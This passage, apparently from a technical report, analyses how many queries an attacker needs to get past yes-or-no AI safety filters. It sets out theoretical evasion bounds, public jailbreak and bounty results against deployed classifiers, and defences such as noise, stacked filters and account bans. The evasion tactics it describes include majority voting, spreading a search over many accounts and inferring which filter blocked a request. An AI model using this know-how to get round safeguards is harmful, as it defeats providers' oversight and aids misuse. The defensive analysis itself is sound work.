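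These exponential lower bounds apply only when the searcher needs an allowed input with close to the smallest possible change. If change is measured by Euclidean distance, a searcher that already has one allowed input needs only a polynomial number of queries to find one with slightly more than √D times the minimum change, where D is the number of features. For 40 features, that is about 6.3 times the minimum. Whether this is good enough depends on the searcher's purpose. A spam message changed six times as much as necessary may still sell the product, while a heavily altered request to a chatbot may no longer be for the forbidden material.

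Evading a classifier can also be much easier than copying it. Nelson and colleagues cite a proof that learning the full boundary of a general convex set takes exponentially many queries. Their own results avoid this because the searcher needs only one suitable input and can leave most of the boundary unknown. A provider therefore cannot assume that a filter that is hard to copy is also hard to evade.

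The upper bounds rest on strong assumptions:

- The classifier is deterministic and does not change during the search.
- The searcher knows which features the classifier uses, and knows that one of its classes is convex.
- The searcher can submit any point in the feature space and see the answer without error.
- Queries have no consequences. Nelson and colleagues note that starting from the desired input makes the searcher's intentions easier to infer, but being inconspicuous is not part of their problem.

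They also list obstacles that a real attacker would face. Answers may be noisy or only partly visible, and the attacker may know only some of the features. Each query must also be a real object such as an email, and it is generally difficult to find an email with the required feature values.

The last obstacle is especially important for a chatbot filter. A neural classifier turns text into lists of numbers, but many such lists correspond to no text, and nothing guarantees that either class is convex, so the figure of 567 queries is not an estimate for such a filter. It does disprove the general claim that hiding the score guarantees a large query budget. With the same one-bit answers, the provable budget ranges from hundreds of queries to hundreds of trillions, depending on the shape of the boundary and on the searcher's knowledge and goal.

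### Lower bounds from an unpredictable boundary

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) derives a lower bound on the number of queries from how hard the classifier's boundary is to predict. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the data distribution and the correct label of every input, but not the random sample on which the classifier was trained. After asking q yes-or-no questions, the attacker must commit to a rule that changes each input by at most a fixed distance. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as the best possible attack with full knowledge of the classifier.

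The proof counts outcomes, much like the one-bit bound. Answers to q questions can form at most 2^q different sequences, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that any single rule succeeds against at most a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced. All the rules together then succeed against a share of at most 2^q·s. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs

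q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

For example, if each rule works against only one classifier in 2⁴⁰, the attacker needs about 40 questions. The bound grows with the variety of boundaries that training can produce.

Głuch and Urbanke apply the theorem to two artificial tasks. In the first, the data lie on two parallel line segments, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Each part of its boundary depends only on nearby examples, so a query in one place reveals little about the rest. They prove that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. In the second task, the data lie on two concentric spheres. They argue that, for a class of simple neural networks, the lower bound on queries is proportional to the dimension of the data. They suggest that linear classifiers and neural networks may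 be much less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers against attackers with a limited number of queries.

Both lower bounds are linear, far below the exponential budget for Needle. They apply only to an attacker who wants a rule that works across the whole distribution of inputs. An attacker who wants to get a single request past a filter may need far fewer queries, because one weak spot is enough.

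## How do these bounds compare with public tests of deployed filters?

In public tests, breaking a well-defended AI filter has taken from a few hours of expert work to several hundred thousand automated queries. Finding a single target among all 40-bit strings, with no feedback from wrong guesses, would take about 550 billion queries on average, so these filters do not behave like needle-in-a-haystack problems. The tests also do not confirm any particular runtime theorem, because deployed filters violate most of the theorems' assumptions.

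### Hours of human effort

Most published numbers come from red-teaming, in which a developer lets people attack its system to find weaknesses. The attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give forbidden answers. Universal jailbreaks work on most questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Developers worry about these most because a dangerous project usually requires answers to many questions.

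The AI company Anthropic protects its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, filters that it trains on examples generated from written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The 183 active participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. In an estimated 4,720 hours, none found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

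The estimate of 4,720 hours has a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It comes from usage logs, which Sharma and colleagues calibrated against the hours that participants reported. They warn that this method may inflate the total. Query bounds for a classifier do not cover faults in the software around it. One submission that at first looked like a universal jailbreak worked only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

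A public demonstration in February 2025 had a different outcome. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

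The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than 7 hours on the second. The Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

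These times depend heavily on what the experts attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that breaking the same model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He called attack time "a pretty rough metric". It leaves out the experts' prior experience and the work of discovering the attacks they reuse. The 10-minute break, for example, used a publicly known vulnerability.

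Hours of testing are also a poor measure of how many queries an attacker could send. Participants in Anthropic's tests sent roughly 80 to 115 queries an hour, but a program can send far more.

### Queries per break

Some reports count queries directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Anthropic's filters. It counts a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column counts attacks that got answers to all eight.

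| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | All eight answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

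The production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its result is better evidence about practical filters than the 2025 prototype's. But the figure of 198,000 is based on a single discovery. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 discoveries on average. If discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test conditions for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the top reward.

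Queries per vulnerability pools the queries of everyone who took part, including those who found nothing, so it is not a single attacker's query budget. Participants in the production test worked about 1,736 hours in total, but the one who succeeded reported working 30 hours, which would be about 3,400 queries at the average pace of 114 an hour.

Universal jailbreaks may exist even where the last column shows zero. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

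Later tests also covered cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, reports a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks. If attempts were independent, this result would still be compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 33,000 attempts. The bounty also tested similar safeguards on an older model, and participants had no programming access to it, which ruled out highly automated attacks.

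The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress against the final safeguards. Within hours, its testers got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to carry out a complete one. How long these safeguards held therefore depends on whether a break means answering a single question or reliably carrying out a complete attack.

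Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes tests by two outside teams. One sent more than 6,500 requests and the other sent more than 6,700 prompts, and neither found a universal jailbreak. These samples are small. At a rate of one discovery per 198,000 queries, 6,500 requests would have only about a 3% chance of producing one.

The same card rates jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain them. The number of queries needed to find a jailbreak mainly affects how easily an attacker can obtain it, and only until someone publishes it.

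### Far fewer queries than a needle

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an automated search broke two deployed classifiers using only their blocked-or-allowed answers. The search took about 660,000 queries to break Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about 800,000 to break OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, in both cases on accounts exempt from bans.

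Finding a 40-bit needle takes, on average, about 830,000 times as many queries as the first count and 690,000 times as many as the second. The chance of finding it within 800,000 queries is about one in 1.4 million. Forty bits is only about five characters of ordinary computer text. The jailbreaks worked on a range of questions that the search had not used, so many harmful inputs could get past each filter, not just one.

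The counts are much less useful for choosing between runtime theorems, because nobody varied the problem size n in these tests, and it is unclear what n would be for a chatbot filter. Without hidden constants, 660,000 queries would fit all of these growth laws:

- n log n, with n of about 60,000
- n², with n of about 800
- n³, with n of about 90
- the Needle bound, with n of about 20

The first three have hidden constants, so almost any n would fit them. A single total for each filter also does not show how much the number of queries varies between runs.

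### Were the filters built for this kind of attacker?

Developers can reply that the test does not represent the attackers they had in mind. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may have smaller query budgets and less time. The Institute's method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since developed mitigations aimed at this attack.

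Anthropic reports that a contractor spent about five days trying the same technique on the newer cyber safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, although it did get some answers to single requests. This is weak evidence that the mitigations work, because the earlier reproduction took several weeks and the contractor tested a different domain, mostly on a variant of an older model.

The reply is strongest for attackers who must find a jailbreak themselves. Using one that somebody else has published takes much less skill, as the Institute's 10-minute jailbreak suggests. A provider can block a published jailbreak only after learning of it.

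### Checking the assumptions

The runtime theorems in the earlier sections assume a search space of known form, usually fixed-length strings or lists of real numbers. But chatbot requests vary in length and may span several messages, and their alphabet is far too large for Krejca and Witt's best bound.

Most of the theorems also assume that the searcher can see a graded score, or at least a ranking of candidates. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues describe calculates a harmfulness score at every token and stops the answer when the score passes a threshold. But users of a binary filter never see that score, so theorems about searches that rely on it do not apply to their searches.

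The theorems assume that the target stays fixed for the whole search. Anthropic let participants in its 2025 demonstration attack one fixed version of its classifiers, but said that in real use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the filter. A search on a deployed system may therefore rely on results from a filter that the provider has already replaced.

A filter that reads only the prompt may be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. This is less likely if the filter also reads the model's reply. Models usually generate replies with some randomness, so the filter may block a prompt once and allow it the next time. Some theorems allow noise, but they make assumptions about it that outsiders cannot check.

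The theorems assume unlimited access and no consequences for failed queries. Real providers can limit accounts or ban users whose queries they repeatedly flag. The Institute's two counts show how many queries the search needed, but they come from accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary account might not have been able to send that many.

In most of the theorems, the search ends when it samples the optimum, but a request that gets past a chatbot's filter is useful only if the model's answer is also correct and detailed. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one type of jailbreak and to 49% with another. The number of queries needed to get past a filter can therefore understate the number needed to get reliable help.

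### Which results carry over

| Result | Does it apply to a deployed filter? |
|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit | Yes, if the searcher learns nothing else from the system, but the resulting lower bound is weak |
| Random sampling needs 1/p queries on average | Yes, while the filter and the way of sampling stay fixed, but p is usually unknown |
| Needle bound | No, because many harmful inputs can get through |
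| EDA runtimes on OneMax, LeadingOnes and similar functions | Only as an analogy, because they need comparable scores and a known structure |
| Convergence of the cross-entropy method | Only as an analogy, because it needs a fixed target and unlimited queries |
| Linear convergence of evolution strategies | Only as an analogy, because it needs real-valued inputs and a ranking |
| Query bounds for evading convex classifiers | Only as an analogy, because nobody has shown that either class is convex |

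The analogies can help a provider choose which features of a filter to measure, such as how much its answers reveal about failed attempts and what share of harmful inputs gets through. They cannot tell the provider how many queries it would take to get past a particular filter. The provider has to estimate that with its own tests, using attackers whose skill, tools and access match those it expects to face.

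## How much do changes to the filter and its answers raise the budget?

Hiding the score can raise the budget to hundreds of billions of queries or only to hundreds, depending on which inputs the filter allows. Random answers usually multiply the budget by a factor that is manageable for the searcher, and they also give ordinary users wrong results. Changing the filter during a search helps only if the changes are large or come quickly compared with the search. The budget is inversely proportional to the share of harmful inputs that pass, so halving that share doubles the budget. A second filter can lower that share, but it gives its full benefit only if its errors are independent of the first filter's.

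### Hiding the score

For a hidden 40-bit string, replacing the OneMax score with a yes-or-no answer raises the budget from 41 queries to about 550 billion, mostly because almost every answer is "blocked". The smaller capacity of a yes-or-no answer explains little of the increase. A score between 0 and 40 carries at most 5.4 bits of information, so giving one bit instead raises Doerr's counting bound only from 7 queries to 39.

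When the blocked inputs form a convex set, however, 567 yes-or-no answers can be enough for 40 features, so how much hiding scores helps depends on the shape of the boundary.

When an image classifier hides its scores, a searcher can construct a substitute. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina et al., 2024) describes attacks that use only the classifier's label, such as "cat" or "bird". These attacks blend a picture of a cat with a picture of a bird and repeatedly halve the range of mixtures to find the point where the label changes. Ten halvings locate that point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the pictures. The distance from the original picture to that point then serves as a graded score. Text has no such smooth mixtures, so hiding scores may protect a chatbot filter better than an image classifier.

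Ordinary users lose little when a provider hides the filter's scores, because its decisions stay the same. If a harmless request is blocked, the user only misses a hint about how close it came to passing.

### Adding noise to a score

Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search*, studied OneMax with normally distributed noise of variance σ² added to every score, and fresh noise for every query. They proved that the cGA finds the optimum with probability tending to 1 within

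O(K · σ² · √n · log(Kn)) rounds, if K grows faster than σ²√n log n.

If σ² grows at most polynomially in n, then so does this bound for a suitable K. Friedrich and colleagues call this property graceful scaling.

The cGA copes with the noise because each comparison changes its model only slightly. With σ = 10, if one string has exactly one more 1-bit than the other, the cGA ranks them incorrectly 47% of the time. The better string still wins slightly more often than it loses, and over many rounds this advantage adds up while the errors largely cancel. The proof assumes an advantage of order 1/σ², but the true advantage is of order 1/σ for large σ, so the bound may overstate the number of queries.

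The (μ+1) EA, an evolutionary algorithm that stores μ strings, does not scale gracefully. In each round, it adds a mutated copy of one string and discards the string with the lowest noisy score. If the noise is strong enough, even the best string is at least half as likely to be discarded as it would be if the choice were random. Mutations of a nearly perfect string usually make it worse, so good strings disappear faster than the algorithm can replace them. If σ² ≥ n³ and μ is at most polynomial in n, then with high probability the algorithm does not find the optimum within any polynomial number of rounds. For n = 1,000, this condition means noise with a standard deviation of at least about 32,000 on a score that ranges from 0 to 1,000.

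Polynomial budgets can still be large. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2021) points out that the cGA's bound exceeds n³ when σ = √n. Ignoring constants, n³ is a billion for n = 1,000, compared with about 6,900 for n log n without noise.

The searcher does not need to know the noise level. Friedrich and colleagues describe a scheme that guesses the variance, runs the search for the corresponding time, and doubles the guess after each failure. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Parameter-less Compact Genetic Algorithm* (2020) gives a bound of about σ⁴n log² n queries, times a slowly growing factor, for a cGA that sets K by restarting. Doubling σ, the standard deviation of the noise, multiplies this bound by 16.

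Noise that makes one algorithm fail may barely affect another. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, compared two versions of the (1+1) EA, which stores one string, on LeadingOnes. The version that scores its stored string again at every comparison tolerates errors in only about log n/n² of evaluations (one in 145,000 for n = 1,000, ignoring constants), while the version that keeps the first score tolerates a constant error rate. On OneMax, *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) shows that if the algorithm tests on the order of log n mutated copies per round, its runtime grows as it would without noise, even under a constant rate of one type of noise.

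The classical cross-entropy method can fail under noise because it selects the top-scoring share of its samples. Dambreville's *Cross-Entropy method* gives an example with two options. Option A always scores 1, while option B scores 2 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of 0. With 100 samples split evenly between the options, about 25 score 2, all of them from B. A search that keeps the best ten therefore settles on B, even though A is better on average. This failure depends on B's scores varying more than A's. If both options had the same noise, the better one would still appear more often among the top samples.

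Dambreville also ran 1,000 random problems, each with 100 options and 100 hidden states that affected the score. The basic method reached 93.9% of the best possible average score. Averaging each option's score over several states raised this to 99%, and weighting samples by their scores instead of keeping the top tenth raised it to 99.1%. A searcher can therefore avoid most of the shortfall with a small change to the method.

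### Random answers from a yes-or-no filter

Suppose a filter gives the wrong answer with probability q, independently for every query. A searcher can repeat each query m times and take the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, the majority is wrong with probability at most

exp(−m(1 − 2q)²/2).

The number of repeats needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q)², where q is the chance that an answer is wrong. For q = 40%, this factor is 25. Taking the majority of 25 answers reduces the error from 40% to about 15%, and taking the majority of about 130 reduces it to 1%. If a search needs 567 correct answers in a row, the bound gives about 550 repeats of each for about a 1% chance of any error, which raises the total from 567 queries to about 310,000.

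A filter with this error rate would be useless in practice, because it would block 40% of harmless requests and let through 40% of harmful ones. An attacker would not need a search method, since a harmful request would get through after 2.5 attempts on average. The majority-vote calculation matters only if the noise affects the reported answer but not the decision. A chatbot cannot easily separate the reported answer from the decision, because users see whether they received a reply.

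The provider could limit the randomness to extra blocking, so that random errors never let a harmful request through. If the filter randomly blocked 40% of the requests it would otherwise allow, random sampling would need 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as many queries. The budget would rise by only two-thirds, while ordinary users would lose 40% of their legitimate requests.

Random noise has a similar drawback in image classifiers. Zimmer and colleagues report that adding it to each image can raise robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, by almost 13% on a standard set of small pictures. The same noise reduced accuracy on images that were not attacked by almost 30%. The test used an attack designed for classifiers with random answers.

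Zimmer and colleagues reduced this drawback by adding noise only when the classifier was unsure. Attacks that use only labels must search near the boundary, where confidence is low, while most ordinary pictures receive confident labels. Against the same attack, robust accuracy rose by up to 9% on the set with 10 types of picture and by up to 20% on a similar set with 100 types. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 2%. A safety filter might not achieve as good a trade-off, because harmless questions about medicine or chemistry may also lie near its boundary.

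### Errors that stay the same

A filter can also make errors that depend only on the input, so repeating a query always gives the same answer and majority voting over identical queries is useless. *Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues, 2022) analyses the corresponding version of OneMax, in which each string has its own fixed random addition to the score.

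Fixed noise stops simple local search almost immediately. A method that flips one bit at a time accepts a new string only if its noisy score is at least as high as the current one, so it tends to accept strings whose scores were raised by noise, which are then harder to replace. Even with noise of constant variance, the search improves at most log² n times with high probability, so it ends with only slightly more than half the bits correct. The (1+1) EA also stalls near n/2 correct bits under slightly stronger noise.

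The cGA still reaches any fixed share of correct bits below 100% in an expected number of rounds of order K√n·σ², for large enough K. While its model remains spread out, it almost never samples the same string twice, so fixed noise acts like fresh noise. The theorem does not guarantee that the cGA will find the exact optimum, because a different string may have the highest noisy score.

Like the other results on noisy scores, this theorem requires a graded score, so it does not apply directly to a binary filter. It does show that giving each input a fixed error only stops a searcher from averaging out errors by repeating the same input. The searcher can still learn from many different inputs if their errors are independent and the inputs share some underlying pattern. Fixed errors do not help ordinary users either, because someone whose harmless request is wrongly blocked gains nothing by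 resending it.

### Changing the filter during the search

Changes raise the budget most when they make what a search has learned obsolete. On Needle with N possible strings, picking a new allowed string at random after every query only about doubles the average budget, from (N + 1)/2 queries to N. Random sampling with success rate p does not slow down if the changes leave p the same.

Changes to the filter can set back a search that follows scores more than one that ignores them. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) describes the first runtime analysis of a problem that changes during the search, by Stefan Droste. He studied the (1+1) EA on a version of OneMax in which one random bit of the target changes with some probability at each step. The expected runtime is polynomial if this probability is O(log n/n) and superpolynomial if it is of a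 larger order.

A rough calculation explains this threshold. If the target changes by one bit every s steps, it creates wrong bits at a rate of 1/s. The search corrects each wrong bit at a rate of about 1/(en) per step, where e is about 2.718. The two rates balance at en/s wrong bits, and the chance of having none at a given moment is about exp(−en/s). For n = 1,000:

- With one change per 1,000 steps, the search typically has about three wrong bits and matches the target about 7% of the time.
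- With one change per 100 steps, it typically has about 27 wrong bits and matches the target in about one step in 640 billion.

Making the changes ten times as frequent turns an easy search into a hopeless one, but only if success requires an exact match. With the more frequent changes, the search still gets 97% of the bits right, which would be enough against a filter that lets through everything close to the target.

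Changing how a filter weighs its features can have much less effect than moving the target. In *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments*, Hasebe, Lengler and Ravi (2026) studied scores that add up a positive weight for each 1 in an n-bit string. The weights change at every step, but the all-ones string always scores highest. If each bit flips with probability χ/n, the (1+1) EA needs O(n log n) steps when χ is below a threshold and exponentially many when it is above. The threshold is about 2.77 for weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and about 1.59 for Dynamic BinVal, which shuffles the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on at every step.

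With χ = 3 on Dynamic BinVal, the search gets stuck with about 73% of the bits correct. The usual choice, χ = 1, is below both thresholds, so a searcher who uses it still finishes in O(n log n) steps.

An EDA's runtime on Dynamic BinVal also depends on its settings. Florescu and colleagues proved that a cGA with steps small enough to avoid genetic drift needs more than n² rounds. A single bit decides each comparison, so each bit receives useful information in only about one round in n, compared with one in √n on OneMax. With larger steps, the cGA makes mistakes but corrects them quickly, and its runtime is close to linear in n.

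Theorists have studied how well a search that gets only yes-or-no answers holds on to a working input. *Populations can be essential in tracking dynamic optima* (Dang, Jansen and Lehre, 2016) analyses a function that allows every string within a certain distance of a target. The target moves by a few bits at random intervals averaging a fixed multiple of n steps. The (1+1) EA starts at the centre of the allowed region. Because all strings inside score the same, random mutations carry it toward the edge, and a later move of the target leaves it outside. It then wanders without guidance and, with overwhelming probability, spends only a tiny share of an exponentially long run inside the region.

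A large enough population can stay in the region because some of its strings remain allowed after each move, and selection fills the next generation with mutated copies of them. The theorem assumes that selection is strong enough and that the population starts inside the region, so it does not bound the time needed to find a first success. It suggests that an attacker with many different working inputs is harder to shut out than an attacker with one. Frequent changes do not always help the defender. Dang and colleagues cite an earlier study showing that some problems become easier when the function changes more often.

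### How fast providers change their safeguards

Providers can repair known weaknesses quickly. OpenAI says it fixed vulnerabilities reported by CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, in one business day. CAISI had combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking an AI agent, and its attack succeeded about half the time. VentureBeat reports that red teams found seven universal exploits in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and that the company deployed fixes for the weaknesses found in testing before launch.

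Some weaknesses require larger changes. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture after government testers found a particularly severe universal jailbreak. Such a change could invalidate more of a searcher's earlier results than a patch against one jailbreak would.

Even daily updates are slow compared with an automated search. At one query per second, a searcher sends 86,400 queries between updates. At that rate, the 660,000 queries used to break Anthropic's classifiers in the UK AI Security Institute's test would take about eight days. Such a search would be very unlikely to finish if every daily update erased all progress, but most of the progress could survive if each update only blocked a few known jailbreaks.

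Repair time also starts only when the provider learns of a weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Someone who intends to misuse a jailbreak has no reason to report it, so the provider has to detect the search or its results.

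Frequent changes inconvenience ordinary users. A request that worked yesterday may fail today, and businesses that build products on a model must retest those products. Hurried patches may also block harmless requests that resemble the reported attack.

### Letting fewer harmful inputs through

Random sampling needs 1/p queries on average, where p is the share of sampled harmful inputs that gets through the filter, so a provider can raise the budget by lowering p. It can do this by blocking more requests or by training a filter that separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately. In the table's invented example, the filter's scores for harmless and harmful requests follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 4 apart.

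| Change to the filter | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests allowed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4.7% | 21 |
| Stricter threshold | 5% | 0.9% | 108 |
| Better training (averages 5 apart) | 1% | 0.4% | 267 |

The stricter threshold raises the budget about fivefold but blocks five times as many harmless requests. Better training raises it nearly thirteenfold without inconveniencing ordinary users, although the provider has to pay for the training.

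In practice, providers also accept some false alarms for the sake of security. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that Anthropic made the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 cautious, knowing they would sometimes block harmless requests.

Public tests suggest that stronger safeguards can make attacks much harder. When the UK AI Security Institute compared two models, the expert effort needed differed 40-fold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, measures the cost of an attack in dollars. A universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked in every tested domain, cost $58 to develop for Grok 4.5, the weakest of four models. The testers found none for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would probably cost more than $14,000, over 240 times as much.

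These comparisons do not isolate the effect of a smaller p, because the models differed in other ways too.

### Combining several filters

With two filters, a harmful input has to pass both. The share that does so is

p = p₁ · p₂|₁,

where p₁ is the share that passes the first filter and p₂|₁ is the share of those inputs that also passes the second. If the filters' errors are independent, p₂|₁ equals the second filter's usual pass rate. Two filters that each let through 1% of harmful inputs then let through one in 10,000 together, and the average budget rises from 100 queries to 10,000.

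Even a weak correlation removes most of this gain. In the table, each filter still lets through 1% of harmful inputs.

| Correlation between the filters' errors | Harmful inputs that pass both | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.020% | about 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | about 920 |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | about 200 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 |

Filters trained on similar examples are likely to make some of the same errors. Zimmer and colleagues note that altered images designed to fool one neural network often fool another trained on similar data. Multiplying two filters' separate pass rates can therefore greatly overstate the budget, so a provider has to measure how many harmful inputs pass both. The provider should also repeat the measurement with inputs from a determined attacker, since errors that look independent on ordinary test data may coincide on unusual inputs.

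Giving one filter more context can help more than adding separate filters. In Anthropic's bounty tests, participants needed about twice as many queries per vulnerability when a single filter read the prompt and answer together as when separate filters checked the input and output. Separate filters may miss harmful content that an attacker has split between the prompt and the answer so that neither looks dangerous alone.

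Extra filters also produce extra false alarms. If two filters each block 1% of harmless requests, together they block up to 2%. Running the second filter only on requests that the first flags as suspicious reduces false alarms and saves computing power, but it gives no protection against harmful requests that the first filter passes.

The benefit of a second filter also depends on whether users can tell which filter blocked a request. Suppose each filter checks a different part of the request, and 1% of the possible versions of each part pass. If the system reveals which filter blocked a request, a searcher can find a passing version of each part in turn, using about 200 queries instead of the 10,000 needed to get both right at once. A chatbot may reveal this by accident, because an answer that stops halfway shows that the prompt passed the input filter. The provider could withhold every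 answer until all checks finish, but users would then wait longer for each reply to start.

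## How much do account limits and monitoring across queries raise the budget?

Account limits and monitoring make a search's queries more expensive and can stop the search before it succeeds, but they don't change how many queries it needs. If a provider closes each account at its tenth flagged query, a search of 500,000 queries, half of them flagged, uses up about 25,000 accounts. Few individuals could open that many, but companies have run campaigns on that scale. Monitors that compare accounts have caught simple coordinated campaigns in tests, but only when the coordinated accounts made up a large share of those monitored.

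### Why a flagged query costs more

A runtime theorem counts every query equally, whatever the answer. This suits engineering, where testing a bad design takes about as much computing time as testing a good one. But the provider of a safety filter can record a blocked request and act on it, while an allowed request looks like ordinary use. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that detected queries should count for more because they can lead to throttling or account suspension.

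Suppose every query costs c and every flagged query costs an extra f. If a search makes N queries and the filter flags a share q of them, the total cost is

N·c + N·q·f.

If each query costs 1 cent (c) and each flag adds 50 cents (f), a search of one million queries costs $15,000 when the filter flags 1% of them. A search of 100,000 queries costs $46,000 when the filter flags 90%. The second search is ten times better by query count, the measure used in runtime theorems, but costs about three times as much.

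For random sampling against a filter, the number of flagged queries nearly equals the total number of queries, because the search ends at its first success and every earlier query was flagged. The two counts can differ widely for a search that learns from both flagged and unflagged queries, such as one that finds a boundary by repeated halving. The runtime theorems for EDAs and evolution strategies do not bound the number of flags, because the algorithms they cover receive scores or rankings rather than a filter's yes-or-no answers.

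### How many accounts a search uses up

A provider can make flags expensive by closing an account at its k-th flag. If the filter flags a share q of the queries, flags arrive once every 1/q queries on average, so an account lasts k/q queries. A search of N queries triggers about Nq flags and therefore uses up about

Nq/k accounts.

The numbers in the table are assumptions, with N = 500,000 throughout.

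| Share of queries flagged (q) | Flags allowed (k) | Queries per account | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 25,000 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 | about 83,000 |
| Nearly 100% | 10 | 10 | 50,000 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 2,500 |

The number of accounts needed is proportional to N, so the rule adds little protection to a weak filter. A search that evades a convex classifier in 567 queries, half of which trigger flags, uses about 28 accounts. Against a filter that lets through 4.7% of harmful requests, random sampling needs 21 queries on average, or about two accounts.

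The protection also depends on the price of an account. At 10 cents each, 25,000 accounts cost $2,500, which an individual could afford. At $50 each, they cost $1.25 million.

Large organisations have already used this many accounts to copy another company's AI models by training their own on the answers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to three AI developers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned. Closing accounts one by one therefore does not stop an operator who can replace them cheaply.

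Those accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, far more than the 20 in the example. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that a later campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, sent more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts between May and July 2026, or about 43,000 per account. At that rate, a search of 500,000 queries would need only about a dozen accounts. An account can send that many queries only if the provider has no reason to close it, so the example needs 25,000 accounts because of the flags, not the number of queries.

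The same rule also closes ordinary users' accounts if the filter flags harmless requests. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day reaches ten flags after 50 days on average if the filter flags 1% of them. At 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's production classifier on ordinary traffic, it takes about 2.7 years.

Letting old flags expire helps, but only if errors are rare. If flags expire after 30 days, the user with a 1% error rate has about an 8% chance of having ten flags at any given time. For the user with a 0.05% error rate, the chance is below one in 100 billion.

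These calculations assume that errors are independent and fall evenly on all users. But a virologist or security researcher may ask many questions that resemble forbidden ones. At an error rate of 5%, such a user would lose their account after ten days.

### Rate limits, identity checks and bans

The controls a provider can place on accounts differ in what they observe and in whom they inconvenience.

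| Control | What the provider observes | What it caps | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
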